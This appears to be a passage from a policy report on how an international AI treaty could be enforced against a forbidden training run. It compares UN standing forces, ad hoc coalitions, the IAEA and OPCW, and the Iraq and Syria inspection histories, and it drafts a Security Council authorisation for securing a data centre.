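| SHIRBRIG | Up to 5,000 troops | A planning staff and a pool of national units | About 1,700 people in Ethiopia and Eritrea, then mostly staff |
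| EU Battlegroups | Two groups of 1,500 | Trained units on a rota, with some gaps | Nothing |
| EU Rapid Deployment Capacity | Up to 5,000 troops | Units, planners and regular exercises | Nothing before its launch in 2025 |
| African Standby Force | About 25,000 troops | Regional headquarters and units of uneven quality | Southern African troops in Mozambique |

### Frontex: a standing force that exists

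Frontex, the EU's border agency, employs its own uniformed officers, the first of whom started work in January 2021. A 2019 EU law set a target of 10,000 people for the agency's standing corps by 2027. Of these, 3,000 would be agency staff, while national services would send 1,500 for about two years and 5,500 for a few months at a time. The corps combines a standing force with earmarked contingents, and national officers would outnumber the agency's own by more than two to one.

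They have executive powers, so they can check travellers' identities, patrol the border and, if the host state authorises it, refuse someone entry. They can also carry weapons and use force with the host's consent. They follow the host's instructions and a plan it has agreed to, and normally work alongside its guards.

A government can usually keep out officers from Frontex, the EU's border agency. Poland did not invite Frontex to help guard its border in 2021, when Belarus was pushing migrants across it. If a country's failure to control its border endangers the Schengen area, within which people travel without border checks, EU ministers can order it by majority vote to accept help. If the country has not complied after 30 days, its neighbours may bring back border checks, but Frontex officers still cannot force their way in.

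Several conditions made the corps possible. EU members already shared detailed border rules, a common budget and a court to settle disputes. Governments with long external borders wanted extra staff, and other governments were willing to pay because anyone who crossed those borders could travel on to their countries. The corps's officers also use their powers on individual travellers, so a host government gains help without exposing itself to much pressure.

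An AI treaty could create similar rules and even a court. Getting host governments to want the help would be much harder, since the officers might come to close a project the government was paying for.

### Arguments for and against a standing force

The best argument for a standing force is speed. Its members have already trained together, and no parliament has to debate whether to release them. Notre Dame Magazine reports that assembling a UN force has sometimes taken six months after authorisation. Urquhart hoped that such a force would deter violence simply by being available. This could work against a militia that expected the Security Council to act, but not against one with an ally on the Council that could veto deployment.

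Independence is a more limited advantage. UN employees would have no national commander to ask for different instructions, and no single government could withdraw a vital unit halfway through an operation. But governments would still have to authorise each deployment, provide the aircraft and pay for the force. The Canadian study considered giving the UN its own income, perhaps from a tax on currency transfers or airline tickets, but found little support for the idea. A fee on each chip registered under an AI treaty might be more workable, since owners would already have to declare their chips.

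Critics object that 5,000 light infantry could not defeat the army of even a medium-sized state. Urquhart answered that they would not have to, because he wanted them to fight militias and intervene early in civil wars. That is reasonable for Bosnia or Rwanda, but it concedes that the force was not meant to confront a government that defends a forbidden AI project with its own troops.

Supporters answer objections about cost by saying that acting early is cheaper than dealing with the aftermath, and the Rwandan figures support this. But members save money only if the Security Council sends the force. In a year without a deployment, they would still pay up to $1.5 billion, and the force would only train.

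Money can only partly solve the practical problems of command. The Congressional Research Service lists intelligence and logistics among these problems, and the UN mostly borrows both from its members. Troops from dozens of countries also have to understand their orders, so the Dutch study suggested small units whose members shared a language, with one common language for officers. The study offered no comparable solution for cases where the Security Council changed its mind during an operation.

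Fear of misuse has probably been the main obstacle to these plans. When the UN's peacekeeping committee discussed a rapid reaction force in 1995, some members said its use in internal conflicts would erode state sovereignty, according to *Special Committee calls for careful study of 'rapid reaction force'*. Urquhart himself later wrote in The New York Review of Books that many people saw a standing force as "a harbinger of interventionism and supranationalism". He answered that only the Security Council could deploy it. This would reassure the five permanent members, who could veto any operation, far more than the states where the force was likely to be sent.

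Individual abuses are a separate danger. Bozickovic (1993), in *The Urquhart debate*, warned that UN volunteers might look like mercenaries, and Urquhart relied on good leadership and careful recruitment to prevent this. Those safeguards may not be enough. In 2022 the EU's anti-fraud office found that managers at Frontex, the EU border agency, had failed to deal properly with evidence that Greek border guards were illegally forcing migrants back to sea, and Frontex's director resigned. A force that enters laboratories would need an outside body to hear complaints and publish its findings.

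Notre Dame Magazine explains that the planners of the Emergency Peace Service limited it to about 15,000 people to calm fears that the UN would become too strong. A larger force could do more, but fewer governments would agree to create it.

### What such a force could do at a data centre

In a cooperating state, local police could usually close a data centre faster than any international force. But few police forces can trace every copy of a model's weights or tell whether someone has altered the training logs. A small international team with those skills could work beside the local police. It could also assure other governments that the project had stopped, since a rival would be slow to believe the host's own police. Afterwards, the team could guard the sealed chips, much as Lie's guards would have patrolled neutral sites.

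If the government of a weak state is behind the project, the Security Council could authorise a standing force to enter without its consent, and a few hundred trained soldiers could take a lightly guarded building. They would still need someone to fly them there, and the local army would have to stand aside. The AU authorised 5,000 troops for Burundi, one of the poorest countries in the world, but gave up when the president threatened to resist. A standing force could not carry out such an operation in the United States or China.

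Full-time staff would be most valuable at medium-sized sites, where arriving sooner could keep a site below the MIRI draft's training limit. After the draft's six-day inspection procedure, a full-time team that needed another 48 hours would arrive on the eighth day. This would be too late at a site with 10,000 chips but soon enough at one with 1,000, which would take 29 days to reach the limit, or 12 on the faster assumptions. A brigade on SHIRBRIG's schedule would arrive between the 21st and 36th day, even if governments agreed at once to send it. At the smaller site, that might be soon enough on the slower assumptions but would be too late on the faster ones.

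Such a team could be small. The later versions of the Emergency Peace Service would cost about $110,000 per person a year, so 300 people would cost about $33 million a year, roughly the price of the thousand chips they might be sent to switch off. Engineers who understand large AI clusters earn much more than peacekeepers, so the true cost might be several times higher. If governments would not pay for 300 people, they could start with a planning staff the size of SHIRBRIG's to keep site plans up to date, arrange flights and visas in advance, and run practice shutdowns with the local police.

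## Assembling a coalition after the breach

The Security Council has no Article 43 forces, so it asks member states to volunteer theirs when it wants force used. It adopts a resolution authorising them to use "all necessary means" towards a stated aim, and the governments that want to take part send their own forces under their own commanders. Since 1990 it has done this in more than a dozen countries, including Somalia, Bosnia and Mali.

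Usually one government leads. It decides to act, recruits partners, negotiates the resolution and supplies the headquarters, most of the transport and often most of the troops. Other governments choose whether to join, and most that join pay their own costs.

Few lawyers still doubt that this method is legal, although the UN Charter does not describe it. The Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, affirmed the Council's power to authorize force in *Authorization of the Use of Force by the United Nations* (2011), but said the Council must first make a determination under Article 39. Authorizing a coalition therefore requires the same vote as any other Chapter VII measure, and any permanent member can veto it.

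### From crisis to arrival

| Force | Start of the crisis | Authorisation | First arrival or action | Wait after authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saar, 1934–35 | None; vote due 13 January 1935 | 8 December 1934 | About 20 December | 12 days |
| Korea, 1950 | 25 June | 27 June | 1 July (ground troops) | 4 days |
| First UN Emergency Force, 1956 | 29 October | 5 November | 15 November | 10 days |
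| Kuwait, 1990–91 | 2 August | 29 November | 17 January (attack) | 49 days |
| Rwanda, French-led, 1994 | 7 April | 22 June | 23 June | 1 day |
| East Timor, 1999 | 4 September | 15 September | 20 September | 5 days |
| Libya, 2011 | Mid-February | 17 March | 19 March | 2 days |
| Haiti, Kenyan-led | October 2022 (request for help) | 2 October 2023 | 25 June 2024 | 267 days |
| Haiti, Gang Suppression Force | Replaced the Kenyan-led mission | 30 September 2025 | About 1,500 of 5,500 in place a year later | Still incomplete |
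| Gaza | October 2025 (ceasefire) | 17 November 2025 | None by 3 December 2026 | 381 days so far |

Two of these are not strictly ad hoc coalitions. The Saar force arrived before anyone had broken a rule, and the UN itself commanded the Emergency Force of 1956. But governments volunteered the troops for both at short notice, so both help in judging how quickly a coalition could assemble.

The Saar was a coal-mining region that the League of Nations had governed since 1920. Its people were about to vote on whether to rejoin Germany, and the local police could not guarantee order. France was the obvious source of help, but its troops would have infuriated the Germans. On 5 December 1934 Britain offered to send soldiers if other countries did the same and if both France and Germany agreed (Hansard, 1934). On 8 December the League's Council invited Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden to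 send troops, and all four accepted within two days (Hansard, 1934). The Waikato Times' *Saar Plebiscite* (1934) reported on 24 December that the force was complete except for some British armoured cars.

The force had 3,300 men, according to a later UN Secretariat paper on precedents for international forces. France, Germany and the Saar shared the costs of transport and extra upkeep. Time's *Peace Army* recounts that the British, French and Italians had persuaded the Council to leave out Soviet and Czechoslovak soldiers, whom many Germans hated. The vote was peaceful, and the troops went home within weeks. In 1920, the League had planned to send about 1,800 men to supervise a vote in Vilna, a city that Poland and Lithuania both claimed, but according to the Secretariat paper it dropped the plan after Switzerland refused to let the troops cross its territory.

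The United States was fighting in Korea almost from the start because it had four divisions occupying Japan. President Truman committed aircraft and ships hours before the Security Council recommended military help. The first American infantry, only about 500 men, landed on 1 July, and North Korean tanks drove through their position four days later. British ground troops, the first to join the Americans, did not arrive until the end of August.

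The General Assembly created the Emergency Force in 1956 to supervise the ceasefire in Egypt after Britain, France and Israel attacked. The force did not rely on a neighbouring country for support. Countries as far away as Colombia and India sent troops, who gathered at an airfield near Naples, and the United States helped fly in equipment. The force moved quickly partly because the invaders were under heavy pressure to leave and Egypt agreed to let it in. Egypt also had a say in which troops came, and turned away a Canadian infantry battalion whose uniforms looked too British.

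After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, American troops reached Saudi Arabia within a week. They came at the Saudi government's invitation, under Article 51, and needed no Security Council vote. The Council authorised force almost four months later and gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to withdraw. The coalition used the time to assemble more than half a million American troops and several hundred thousand others. The delay was partly deliberate, since several governments wanted to give sanctions time to work.

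East Timor voted for independence from Indonesia in August 1999, and militias backed by the Indonesian army began killing people and burning towns. Australia offered to lead a force, and Indonesia accepted it on 12 September under strong American pressure. The Council authorized the force three days later, and troops landed five days after that. At its peak the force had about 11,500 people from 23 countries, roughly half of them Australian. In Libya, French aircraft attacked government tanks outside Benghazi two days after the Council's vote.

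In October 2022, Haiti's government asked for help against armed gangs, but no country offered to lead a force until Kenya did in July 2023. The Council approved the mission that October. A Kenyan court then blocked the deployment until the two governments had signed an agreement, and the first police landed in June 2024. The mission never had much more than 1,000 of the 2,500 people it needed.

In September 2025 the Council replaced it with a Gang Suppression Force of up to 5,500 personnel. The force has the power to arrest and detain people, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force* (2026). A year later it had about 1,500 personnel, and the American ambassador to the UN expected another 4,000 over the following months, according to enikos.gr's *Αϊτή* (2026). In July 2026 the force's representative told the Council that it had set up a command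 structure and a first base but was still in an early phase, according to ABC Color's *La ONU renueva seis meses el mandato de la fuerza* (2026).

The stabilisation force for Gaza has taken even longer. The Council authorised it in November 2025 to help disarm the territory, secure its borders, protect aid and train a new Palestinian police force. Disputes over Hamas's disarmament and Israel's withdrawal delayed it, according to Xinhua's *Gaza stabilization force to deploy 500 troops in 60 days, commander says* (2026). Israel's cabinet approved a first contingent on 29 November 2026. Four days later the force's American commander, Jasper Jeffers, said he could receive up to 500 troops within 60 days.

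Those troops would go to Rafah, in an area under Israeli military control. Berman (2026) reports in *ISF forces to be based in Rafah, will focus initially on prep* that Morocco, Kosovo and Albania have formally agreed to contribute, and that talks continue with Kazakhstan, Uganda and Burundi, among others. The United States commands the force but will not send its own soldiers into Gaza, according to tportal's *Otkriveni detalji o mirovnoj misiji u Gazi*.

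### What the data on UN missions show

Ten cases are too few to show what makes a force fast. The best statistical evidence comes from peacekeeping missions under UN command, which also depend on states volunteering troops. In *Only as fast as its troop contributors*, Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman (2021) studied 28 UN missions of at least 1,000 troops deployed between 1991 and 2015. They divided each country's contribution into units of 100 soldiers and counted the months from the Security Council's resolution to each unit's arrival. The median wait ranged from one month in Somalia in 1992 to over a year in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

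They then used a Cox model, a statistical method for studying how long it takes for something to happen. It estimates how much each characteristic of a country or mission raises or lowers the chance that a unit which has not yet arrived will do so in a given month. Three results stand out:

- Countries that spend less on each soldier deploy faster. The UN pays every government the same amount, $1,428 per soldier per month at the time of the study, which is worth more to a poor army than to a rich one. A fall of one standard deviation in spending per soldier raised the monthly chance of arrival by about 20%.
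- If a country was hosting refugees from the conflict, the chance was 65% higher. The number of refugees made no difference.
- If a country's parliament had to approve the deployment, the chance was about 26% lower, which raised the median wait from four months to six. Norway's government can send troops without a vote, and its average wait was four months. Sweden often needs one, and its average was over a year.

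Military strength helped only in the first months, when countries with their own aircraft and supplies could start without waiting for the UN. Neither peacekeeping experience nor the distance between capitals made a clear difference. Missions also became slower after the 1990s, despite the UN's attempts to speed them up. In 2015, for example, it created a readiness register whose top level commits governments to send listed units within 60 days. According to the UN, only eleven units have deployed from that level.

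Lundgren and colleagues are cautious about the effect of money, because its size varied with how they measured it. The result on parliaments also depended on which data they included. Because governments' pledges are confidential, the study counts only troops who eventually arrived and leaves out those who were pledged but never came. A mission like the one in Haiti, which waited for people who never arrived, would therefore look faster in this data than it was.

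### Does a willing neighbour make the difference?

The cases suggest that a coalition is fast when a capable state wants to act and already has forces nearby, and slow or short of troops otherwise. Korea, East Timor and Libya fit this pattern well, and Rwanda fits it too. The 19 governments on the UN's standby list declined to send troops to Rwanda. A month later, France asked for permission to lead its own operation, and its soldiers crossed the border from Zaire the day after the Security Council agreed.

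A government's willingness to act matters much more than its distance from the conflict. Haiti is less than two hours' flight from Miami, and the United States has the strongest armed forces in the world, but it preferred to help pay for other countries' police. In Gaza it has provided a commander and staff officers and left other governments to supply the infantry. The refugee result supports this, since governments moved faster when a conflict had already affected them at home. The same study found no clear effect of distance, but this is weaker evidence because a government's nearest troops may be far from its capital.

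The Saar and Suez forces show that a coalition can manage without a powerful neighbour if everyone who could obstruct it agrees to let it in. The Gaza force has had bases and a logistics centre ready, but it could not enter until Israel allowed it.

The short waits in the table also slightly understate the delay, because governments tend to ask for a resolution when they are nearly ready to use it. Australia began raising a second brigade to higher readiness in March 1999, six months before it needed one. French and British officers were planning operations over Libya well before the vote. It is fairer to count from the start of the crisis, which gives waits of six days for Korea, just over two weeks for East Timor and Suez, and about a month for Libya.

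At those speeds, a coalition might reach a secret site with 1,000 H100 chips before the site passed the MIRI draft's training limit, but not one with 10,000. Even the estimate for the smaller site is generous, because everyone knew about the invasion of South Korea within hours, while a secret site could go unnoticed for longer. A forbidden training run also wouldn't drive refugees into neighbouring countries, so their governments would have little reason to hurry until it was too late.

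### Permission that stretches

A government that volunteers to lead usually has its own reasons, and the Council has limited control over it after the vote. France had been an ally of the Rwandan government whose soldiers and militias were carrying out the genocide. Its operation saved thousands of people, but many of the genocide's organisers escaped through the zone it protected. In Korea, the Council had recommended helping the South repel the attack and restore peace in the area. By October 1950 the coalition had repelled the attack, and the General Assembly endorsed a much larger aim, a unified Korea. American troops advanced towards the Chinese border, China entered the war, and the fighting lasted until 1953.

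The worst dispute concerned Iraq. Resolution 678 of November 1990 allowed states to use all necessary means to free Kuwait and "to restore international peace and security in the area". It had no expiry date. After the war, Resolution 687 set ceasefire terms that required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. In November 2002, Resolution 1441 found Iraq in "material breach" of those terms and offered it a final opportunity to comply.

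The United States and Britain argued that Iraq's breach had ended the ceasefire and revived the Council's 1990 authorisation to use force. France, Russia and China had voted for Resolution 1441 on the understanding that it did not authorise force automatically, and most international lawyers agreed that only the Council could decide what came next. Britain's attorney general advised on 7 March 2003 that a new resolution would be the safest course, though he thought a reasonable case could be made without one. Britain could not get enough votes for a new resolution. The invasion began on 20 March, while the Council was still receiving reports from its weapons inspectors.

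The argument that Resolution 678's authorization of force had revived was weak. The 1990 coalition had formed to free Kuwait, and in Resolution 687 the Security Council had reserved the decision on any further steps for itself. But the wording of Resolution 678 was loose enough to make the argument possible, and no court ruled on it before the 2003 war. The British international lawyer Michael Wood recounts that the English courts declined to interpret Resolution 1441 when campaigners asked them to in late 2002.

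In Libya the complaint was about how far the coalition went. Resolution 1973 allowed "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation force of any kind (quoted in *Security Council Passes Resolution 1973, Authorizing Use of Force Against Lybia*). Ten members voted for it, and five abstained, including Russia and China. Nine days later the International Progress Organization, a non-governmental group in Vienna, objected that the Council had given interested states almost unlimited authority and could not leave the extent and form of the force entirely to them (IPO, 2011).

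NATO kept bombing for seven months, until rebels had overthrown and killed the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Russia, China, India, Brazil and South Africa accused it of treating a mandate to protect civilians as a mandate to change the government. The coalition's leaders replied that civilians would not be safe while Gaddafi's forces could attack them. They had a point, but on that reasoning the operation could hardly end with Gaddafi still in power, and the governments that abstained had not agreed to remove him. In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria that did not authorise force, and Russia's ambassador cited Libya as a reason. A coalition that goes beyond its mandate may therefore make it harder for later coalitions to get one.

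### Expiry dates, reports and narrow aims

The most common remedy is an expiry date. The Security Council gave France two months in Rwanda, and France left on time. The Council first authorised the Gang Suppression Force for a year, then in September 2026 extended it for only six months, until 31 March 2027. China, Russia and Pakistan abstained, and either China or Russia could have ended the mission by vetoing the extension.

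The Libya mandate had no expiry date, and three of the states leading the coalition could veto any attempt to revoke it. Russia and China could therefore do little more than object until Britain, France and the United States were ready to stop. The Council ended it unanimously eleven days after Gaddafi's death.

A coalition that is slow to assemble can also use up much of its authorised time before it deploys. The Council authorised the Gaza force until the end of 2027, and if the first troops enter at the beginning of February, more than half of that period will already have passed. A violator could try to hold out until the authorisation expired, particularly if a friendly permanent member could block its renewal.

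Reporting duties give less control. States that wanted to act in Libya had to notify the Secretary-General, and the Council has asked for reports every six months on the force in Haiti, according to Infobae's *El Consejo de Seguridad prorroga seis meses la misión contra pandillas* (2026). Such reports help governments decide whether to renew a mandate, but they do little to restrain an operation that may be over in a week. A coalition is also unlikely to dwell on its excesses in its own reports.

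The Institut de Droit International recommends that each Security Council authorisation of force state its objectives, scope and modes of control, and that it be read strictly. Under the Institut's principles, states should not later invoke an authorisation for another purpose, and the Council's silence about an unauthorised attack does not count as approval. These principles would have ruled out the British and American argument for using force against Iraq. But they do not bind the Council, and a narrow aim is harder to write when governments can agree only on vague wording.

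Control can also fail when a government does less than the Council intended. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, points out that states can attach conditions to their troops and that the UN may accept a pledge without knowing the details. In Gaza, the host's interpretation of the mandate matters as much as the contributors'. Israel says the force's only mission is to disarm Hamas, which is much narrower than the Council's mandate (Cornwell, 2026, *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says*). Jeffers has said the troops will begin with basic tasks such as guarding roads and bases. He would not say when Hamas would start handing over its weapons (JNS, *ISF chief says ready to receive up to 500 troops*).

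### A draft authorisation for an AI case

Resolutions authorising force have no prescribed format or mandatory content, as *The United Nations Security Council and the Authorisation of Force* points out. The members of an AI treaty could therefore agree on a text in advance and leave blanks for the details. It might contain the following clauses:

1. The Council determines that the training run at [site], in [state], is a threat to the peace, on the evidence of the inspectors' report of [date].
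2. [Lead state], and other states that notify the Secretary-General, may stop the run, prevent anyone from restarting it and secure the chips, logs and model weights.
3. They may enter the site, cut its power and network links, and use proportionate force against anyone who resists. They may not bomb it, occupy other territory or try to change the government.
4. International inspectors enter with the force and take custody of the weights. No participating state may copy or use them.
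5. The annexed agreements on transit, legal status and costs apply from the day of the vote.
6. The force reports within 24 hours of entering the site and weekly after that. The inspectors report separately.
7. The permission ends when the inspectors certify that the work is complete, or 60 days after the force enters, whichever comes first. It lapses if nobody has entered within 30 days of the vote.
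8. Action at another site or against a later run needs a new decision.

The first clause cannot take effect in advance, because the Council has to make the determination in the actual case, and a permanent member can still veto it. Having the text ready would save some negotiation, but probably not much. Finding a government willing to lead took up most of the year that Haiti waited for a resolution.

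The annexes might save more time. Haiti and the Gang Suppression Force signed an agreement on the force's legal status only in July 2026, almost ten months after the vote. A standard agreement attached to the treaty would be ready on the first day, at least for states that had joined. It could also guarantee the right to cross members' territory, which the League lacked on the way to Vilna.

The fourth clause deals with the temptation to keep what a raid captures, which was weaker for earlier coalitions. The state best able to raid a data centre will often be a leading AI power, and the model inside may be worth more to it than the operation costs. Other governments would have good reason to suspect theft, and the state accused of the breach would certainly allege it. Inspectors from several countries could jointly seal the storage devices, keep whatever evidence they needed, and then destroy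 the weights under observation.

A ban on bombing would slow a coalition somewhat. Aircraft reached Libya two days after the vote, while a ground team might need a week or more. If the Council wanted air strikes, it could authorise them separately, after hearing why nobody could enter the site. This would be slower, but governments would be more likely to accept the standard text if it did not commit them to an air war.

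The limit to one site is a problem if someone has already sent the weights elsewhere. Permission to follow every copy would let the coalition search data centres around the world. The clause could instead cover other sites in the same state if inspectors had traced a copy there. A search in another country would need that government's consent or a new vote.

Sixty days should be enough for a small site. A thousand H100 chips, usually installed eight to a server, would mean about 125 servers, and a few lorries could take them away. A hundred thousand chips would mean 12,500 servers, and the force would probably need an extension to remove them. Counting the sixty days from the force's entry avoids the problem in Gaza, where the mandate's term has been running while the troops wait outside.

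The hardest detail to settle is which state will lead. Treaty members could ask one or two governments in each region to prepare for the role by keeping aircraft and a trained unit on call. Those governments could still refuse after a breach, but the other members would know whom to ask first. Governments whose parliaments must vote on a deployment could seek conditional approval in advance, which might save some of the two months that such votes added to the median wait for UN peacekeepers.

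## Inspecting and reporting while member states enforce

Most proposals for an international AI agency do not give it troops. The agency would inspect, a committee of governments would decide whether someone had broken the rules, and member states would impose any penalty. This arrangement comes from nuclear and chemical arms control, where it has produced good inspections but very uneven enforcement.

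### How the IAEA refers a case

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. A suspected breach goes through these steps:

1. Inspectors report a discrepancy to the Director General, who informs the Board of Governors.
2. The Board may demand urgent action, such as access to a site the state never declared. The state can refuse, and the inspectors cannot force their way in.
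3. The Board votes on whether the state has broken its obligations. A simple majority is enough, and nobody has a veto.
4. If the Board finds a breach, it tells the state to correct it and reports the case to the IAEA's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.
5. The Security Council decides whether to order sanctions or authorise force. Each UN member then applies the sanctions under its own laws and reports back.

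The Board has 35 members. According to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the other 22 members are elected for two years with some regional balance. The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut technical assistance and ask for equipment back. It can also recommend suspending a state's membership rights, but suspension takes a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, in which every member has a seat. When the Board cut most assistance to North Korea in June 1994, North Korea left the agency three days later.

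The Board has sent these cases to the Security Council:

| Referral | What the IAEA reported | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | A secret uranium enrichment programme | The Council, which had already imposed sanctions and inspections, demanded full disclosure |
| Romania, 1992 | A tiny amount of plutonium separated under the fallen dictatorship, which the new government had disclosed | Nothing, and nothing was needed |
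| North Korea, 1993–94 | Refusal to open two suspected waste sites | The Council urged it to comply; a deal with the United States froze its reactors |
| North Korea, 2003 | Expulsion of inspectors | No sanctions until 2006, the year of its first nuclear test |
| Libya, 2004 | A secret programme that Libya had already given up | The Council welcomed Libya's decision |
| Iran, 2006 | Nearly two decades of concealed work | Sanctions from December 2006, relief under the 2015 deal, then snapback |
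| Syria, 2011 | An undeclared reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007 | Nothing; Russia and China opposed action |
| Iran, 2026 | Further non-compliance | The Council took up the case, then deadlocked over its sanctions experts |

The cases of Romania and Libya were easy because both governments had confessed. Among the others, only Iran in 2006 faced new sanctions within a year of its referral, and those came more than four years after an Iranian opposition group exposed its secret sites in August 2002. The Board took three and a half years to refer the case, partly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Tehran, and sanctions followed ten months later. Between the exposure and the sanctions, a thousand H100 chips could have completed more than fifty runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

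The Board can also decide not to refer a case. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find non-compliance. The decision was defensible because the quantities were small and the government cooperated, but Iran has cited it ever since as evidence that American allies get easier treatment. An AI agency would face the same accusation the first time it excused a company from a friendly country.

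### How the OPCW works

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, including challenge inspections, which a suspected state cannot block alone. Inspectors have to give only 12 hours' notice before arriving in the country. But the host then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, and the inspectors can watch the exits while they wait. The host can also cover equipment unrelated to the suspicion.

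A suspect may therefore have five days to prepare. The delay matters less for chemical weapons, because the breakdown products of nerve agents can stay in soil for years. An AI operator can delete a training log in minutes, and a site with 10,000 H100 chips would finish its forbidden training run two days before the inspectors got in. Copying the Convention's timetable into an AI treaty would be a mistake.

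If the OPCW's Executive Council concludes that a member has broken the rules, it asks the state to correct the problem by a fixed date. If the state does not, the annual conference of all members can suspend some of its rights or, in serious cases, recommend sanctions. In the gravest cases, the OPCW can take the matter to the General Assembly and the Security Council. Wasil and colleagues' own account of the OPCW's powers is broader than their remark that it can only report violations to the Security Council. A recommendation from the conference needs a two-thirds vote at most, and no permanent member of the Security Council can veto it. Governments that wanted to impose sanctions together could cite it as justification, though no government would have to join them.

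### Iraq, 1991–98

The most powerful inspectors of the last century worked in Iraq after the Gulf War. Resolution 687 made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the rest. The inspectors could go anywhere at any time, destroy what they found and interview anyone they chose.

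UNSCOM had few resources of its own. Governments lent it most of its inspectors, the United States lent a U-2 spy plane, Germany lent helicopters, and several intelligence services supplied tips about where to look. UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of 48 missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents.

Iraq resisted from the start. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. In September the Iraqis held another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not give back documents about the nuclear weapons programme. Both times the Security Council backed the inspectors, and Iraq had just lost a war to a coalition whose aircraft were still in the region. In January 1993, after Iraq barred UNSCOM's flights and committed other provocations, the United States, Britain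 and France bombed Iraqi targets, and the flights resumed within days.

The threat weakened as the Council divided. France and Russia wanted to reward Iraq's progress by easing sanctions, while American officials suggested that sanctions would stay as long as Saddam Hussein was in power, which gave him little reason to finish disarming. In October 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors. It backed down two weeks later, with American bombers already in the air, then obstructed the inspectors again. On 16 December the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. The inspectors had left just beforehand, and Iraq did not let any back for almost four years.

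Relying on national intelligence agencies also ruined UNSCOM's reputation. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to spy on the Iraqi leadership. That December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. An AI inspectorate that accepted tips and equipment from the United States or China would run the same risk, and those governments would be at least as tempted to use inspections to learn a leading AI laboratory's secrets.

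After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons in 1991 and kept poor records, so it could not prove that they were gone. A developer that deleted a forbidden model without witnesses would have the same problem, because inspectors could not examine the deleted copy or be sure that no other copies remained. A treaty should therefore forbid violators from destroying model weights until inspectors are present.

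### Syria, 2013–14 and afterwards

On 21 August 2013 Syrian government forces killed hundreds of people with sarin, a nerve agent, in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, but on 14 September the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed on a plan for Syria to surrender its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. The OPCW's Executive Council and the Security Council approved the plan on 27 September, 37 days after the attack.

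The OPCW had inspectors but no means of moving 1,300 tonnes of chemicals through Syria's civil war, so member states provided the transport and security. Russia sent armoured trucks, Syrian troops guarded the convoys, and Danish and Norwegian ships collected the cargo while several navies, including Russia's and China's, escorted them. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea. Syria missed deadlines in December and February, and the last declared chemicals left the country on 23 June 2014.

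The removal of Syria's chemical weapons is the best example of states carrying out what an inspectorate could not. It worked because Russia, Syria's main protector, wanted to prevent an American attack and could press Syria to cooperate. Without the agreement between the United States and Russia, the OPCW would have had a list of Syria's chemicals but no way to remove them.

The agreement did not last. Before the final shipment left, Syrian helicopters had begun dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns. The Security Council had promised to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria broke the deal, but doing so required a new vote, and Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. That April, a Syrian aircraft killed about 90 people with sarin at Khan Shaykhun. In November, Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint UN–OPCW investigation that had blamed the Syrian government, ending the investigation.

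The other members then used the powers that Russia could not veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name those responsible for attacks in Syria. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force, and in April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office, seven years after the chlorine attacks began. The suspension did President Bashar al-Assad little harm. Apart from Western sanctions and American-led air strikes in 2017 and 2018, his government faced few consequences for the violations. Inspectors gained access to sites he had never declared only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

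If the 2013 agreement had listed penalties that took effect by default, like the snapback on Iran, Russia would have needed nine votes in the Council to stop them instead of just its own veto.

### National laws against private violators

The Proliferation Security Initiative relies on states to act and has no inspectorate. The United States launched it in May 2003, after Spanish marines had boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen the previous December and had to let it go because no law forbade the sale. Participating governments promise to use their existing powers to stop cargoes connected with weapons of mass destruction. They can search ships in their own ports or under their own flag and refuse to let suspicious aircraft cross their airspace. More than 100 states have endorsed the initiative, but China and India have not.

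The initiative has no headquarters, budget or vote, so a government that receives a tip can act the same day. The United States has also signed agreements with several countries that register large numbers of foreign ships. If the United States asks to board a Liberian ship, for example, and Liberia does not answer within two hours, the Americans may board it. A similar clause would be excellent in an AI treaty, because leaving a request unanswered usually helps the violator.

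In October 2003 the German government had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port, where officials unloaded the parts. Libya renounced its weapons programmes two months later. American officials credited the Proliferation Security Initiative, but Libya had been negotiating for months, and the governments involved could have stopped the ship without it. Members of the initiative also act voluntarily, so a shipment can still get through if every government along its route ignores the tip.

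In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to pass laws that bar private groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction and to control related exports. The Council acted after investigators exposed the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, whose network had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A committee collects reports on national laws and arranges help for states that want it. More than 180 states have reported at least once, but the resolution sets no penalty for a state that passes a law and never enforces it.

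A resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 could require every country to license large training runs, including states that have joined no AI agreement, where a developer might otherwise move its chips. But Resolution 1540 covers only people and organisations acting without a state's lawful authority. A rule copied from it would not cover a company whose government had approved its project, or the government itself.

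### What the AI proposals leave to states

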